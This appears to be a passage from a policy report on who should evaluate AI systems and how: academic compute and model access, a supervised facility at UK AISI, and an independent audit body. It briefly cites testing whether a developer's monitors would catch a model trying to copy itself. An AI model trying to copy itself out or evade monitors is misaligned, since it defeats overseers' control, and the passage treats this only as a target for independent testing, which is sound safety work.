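The American government already lends computers and data to hundreds of research teams, and Britain could reserve more of its public computing facilities for academics who want to check the government's tests. These academics could then repeat experiments on openly available models and try new methods at a larger scale. They would still not have the weights of models that companies keep private, so governments that fund only computers will mostly expand research on the models that companies choose to release.

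A secure facility could fill part of the gap. A company would supply a model, and academics would study it under supervision without keeping a copy. UK AISI could host the facility, because it already handles unreleased models. To protect the academics' independence, an outside panel would have to choose the projects, and the institute could not be allowed to block a study that criticised its methods.

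### Separate bodies for advice and audit

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer and publish the results. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors would catch a model trying to copy itself, an assessor could try to get past the monitors. Testing a specific claim is more informative than a general statement that the developer takes safety seriously, but the approach works only if the assessor can add important claims that the developer has left out.

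Governments must decide who should evaluate AI systems. Anthropic set 15 December as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Companies have useful experience of what evaluators need, but they also have an interest in who evaluates them, so a government should not let them choose which evaluators receive public money.

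The United States separates similar jobs in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft and airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can criticise the regulator. Britain could likewise keep UK AISI as an adviser to the prime minister and give a separate body the power to audit both AI companies and the institute's tests. Parliament could appoint the new body's head for a fixed term, which would make it harder for a minister to remove that person over an inconvenient report.

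Specialists are scarce, so such a body could start with a few permanent staff and hire academics for particular audits. A useful first task would be to repeat the December network test with the setup error corrected.
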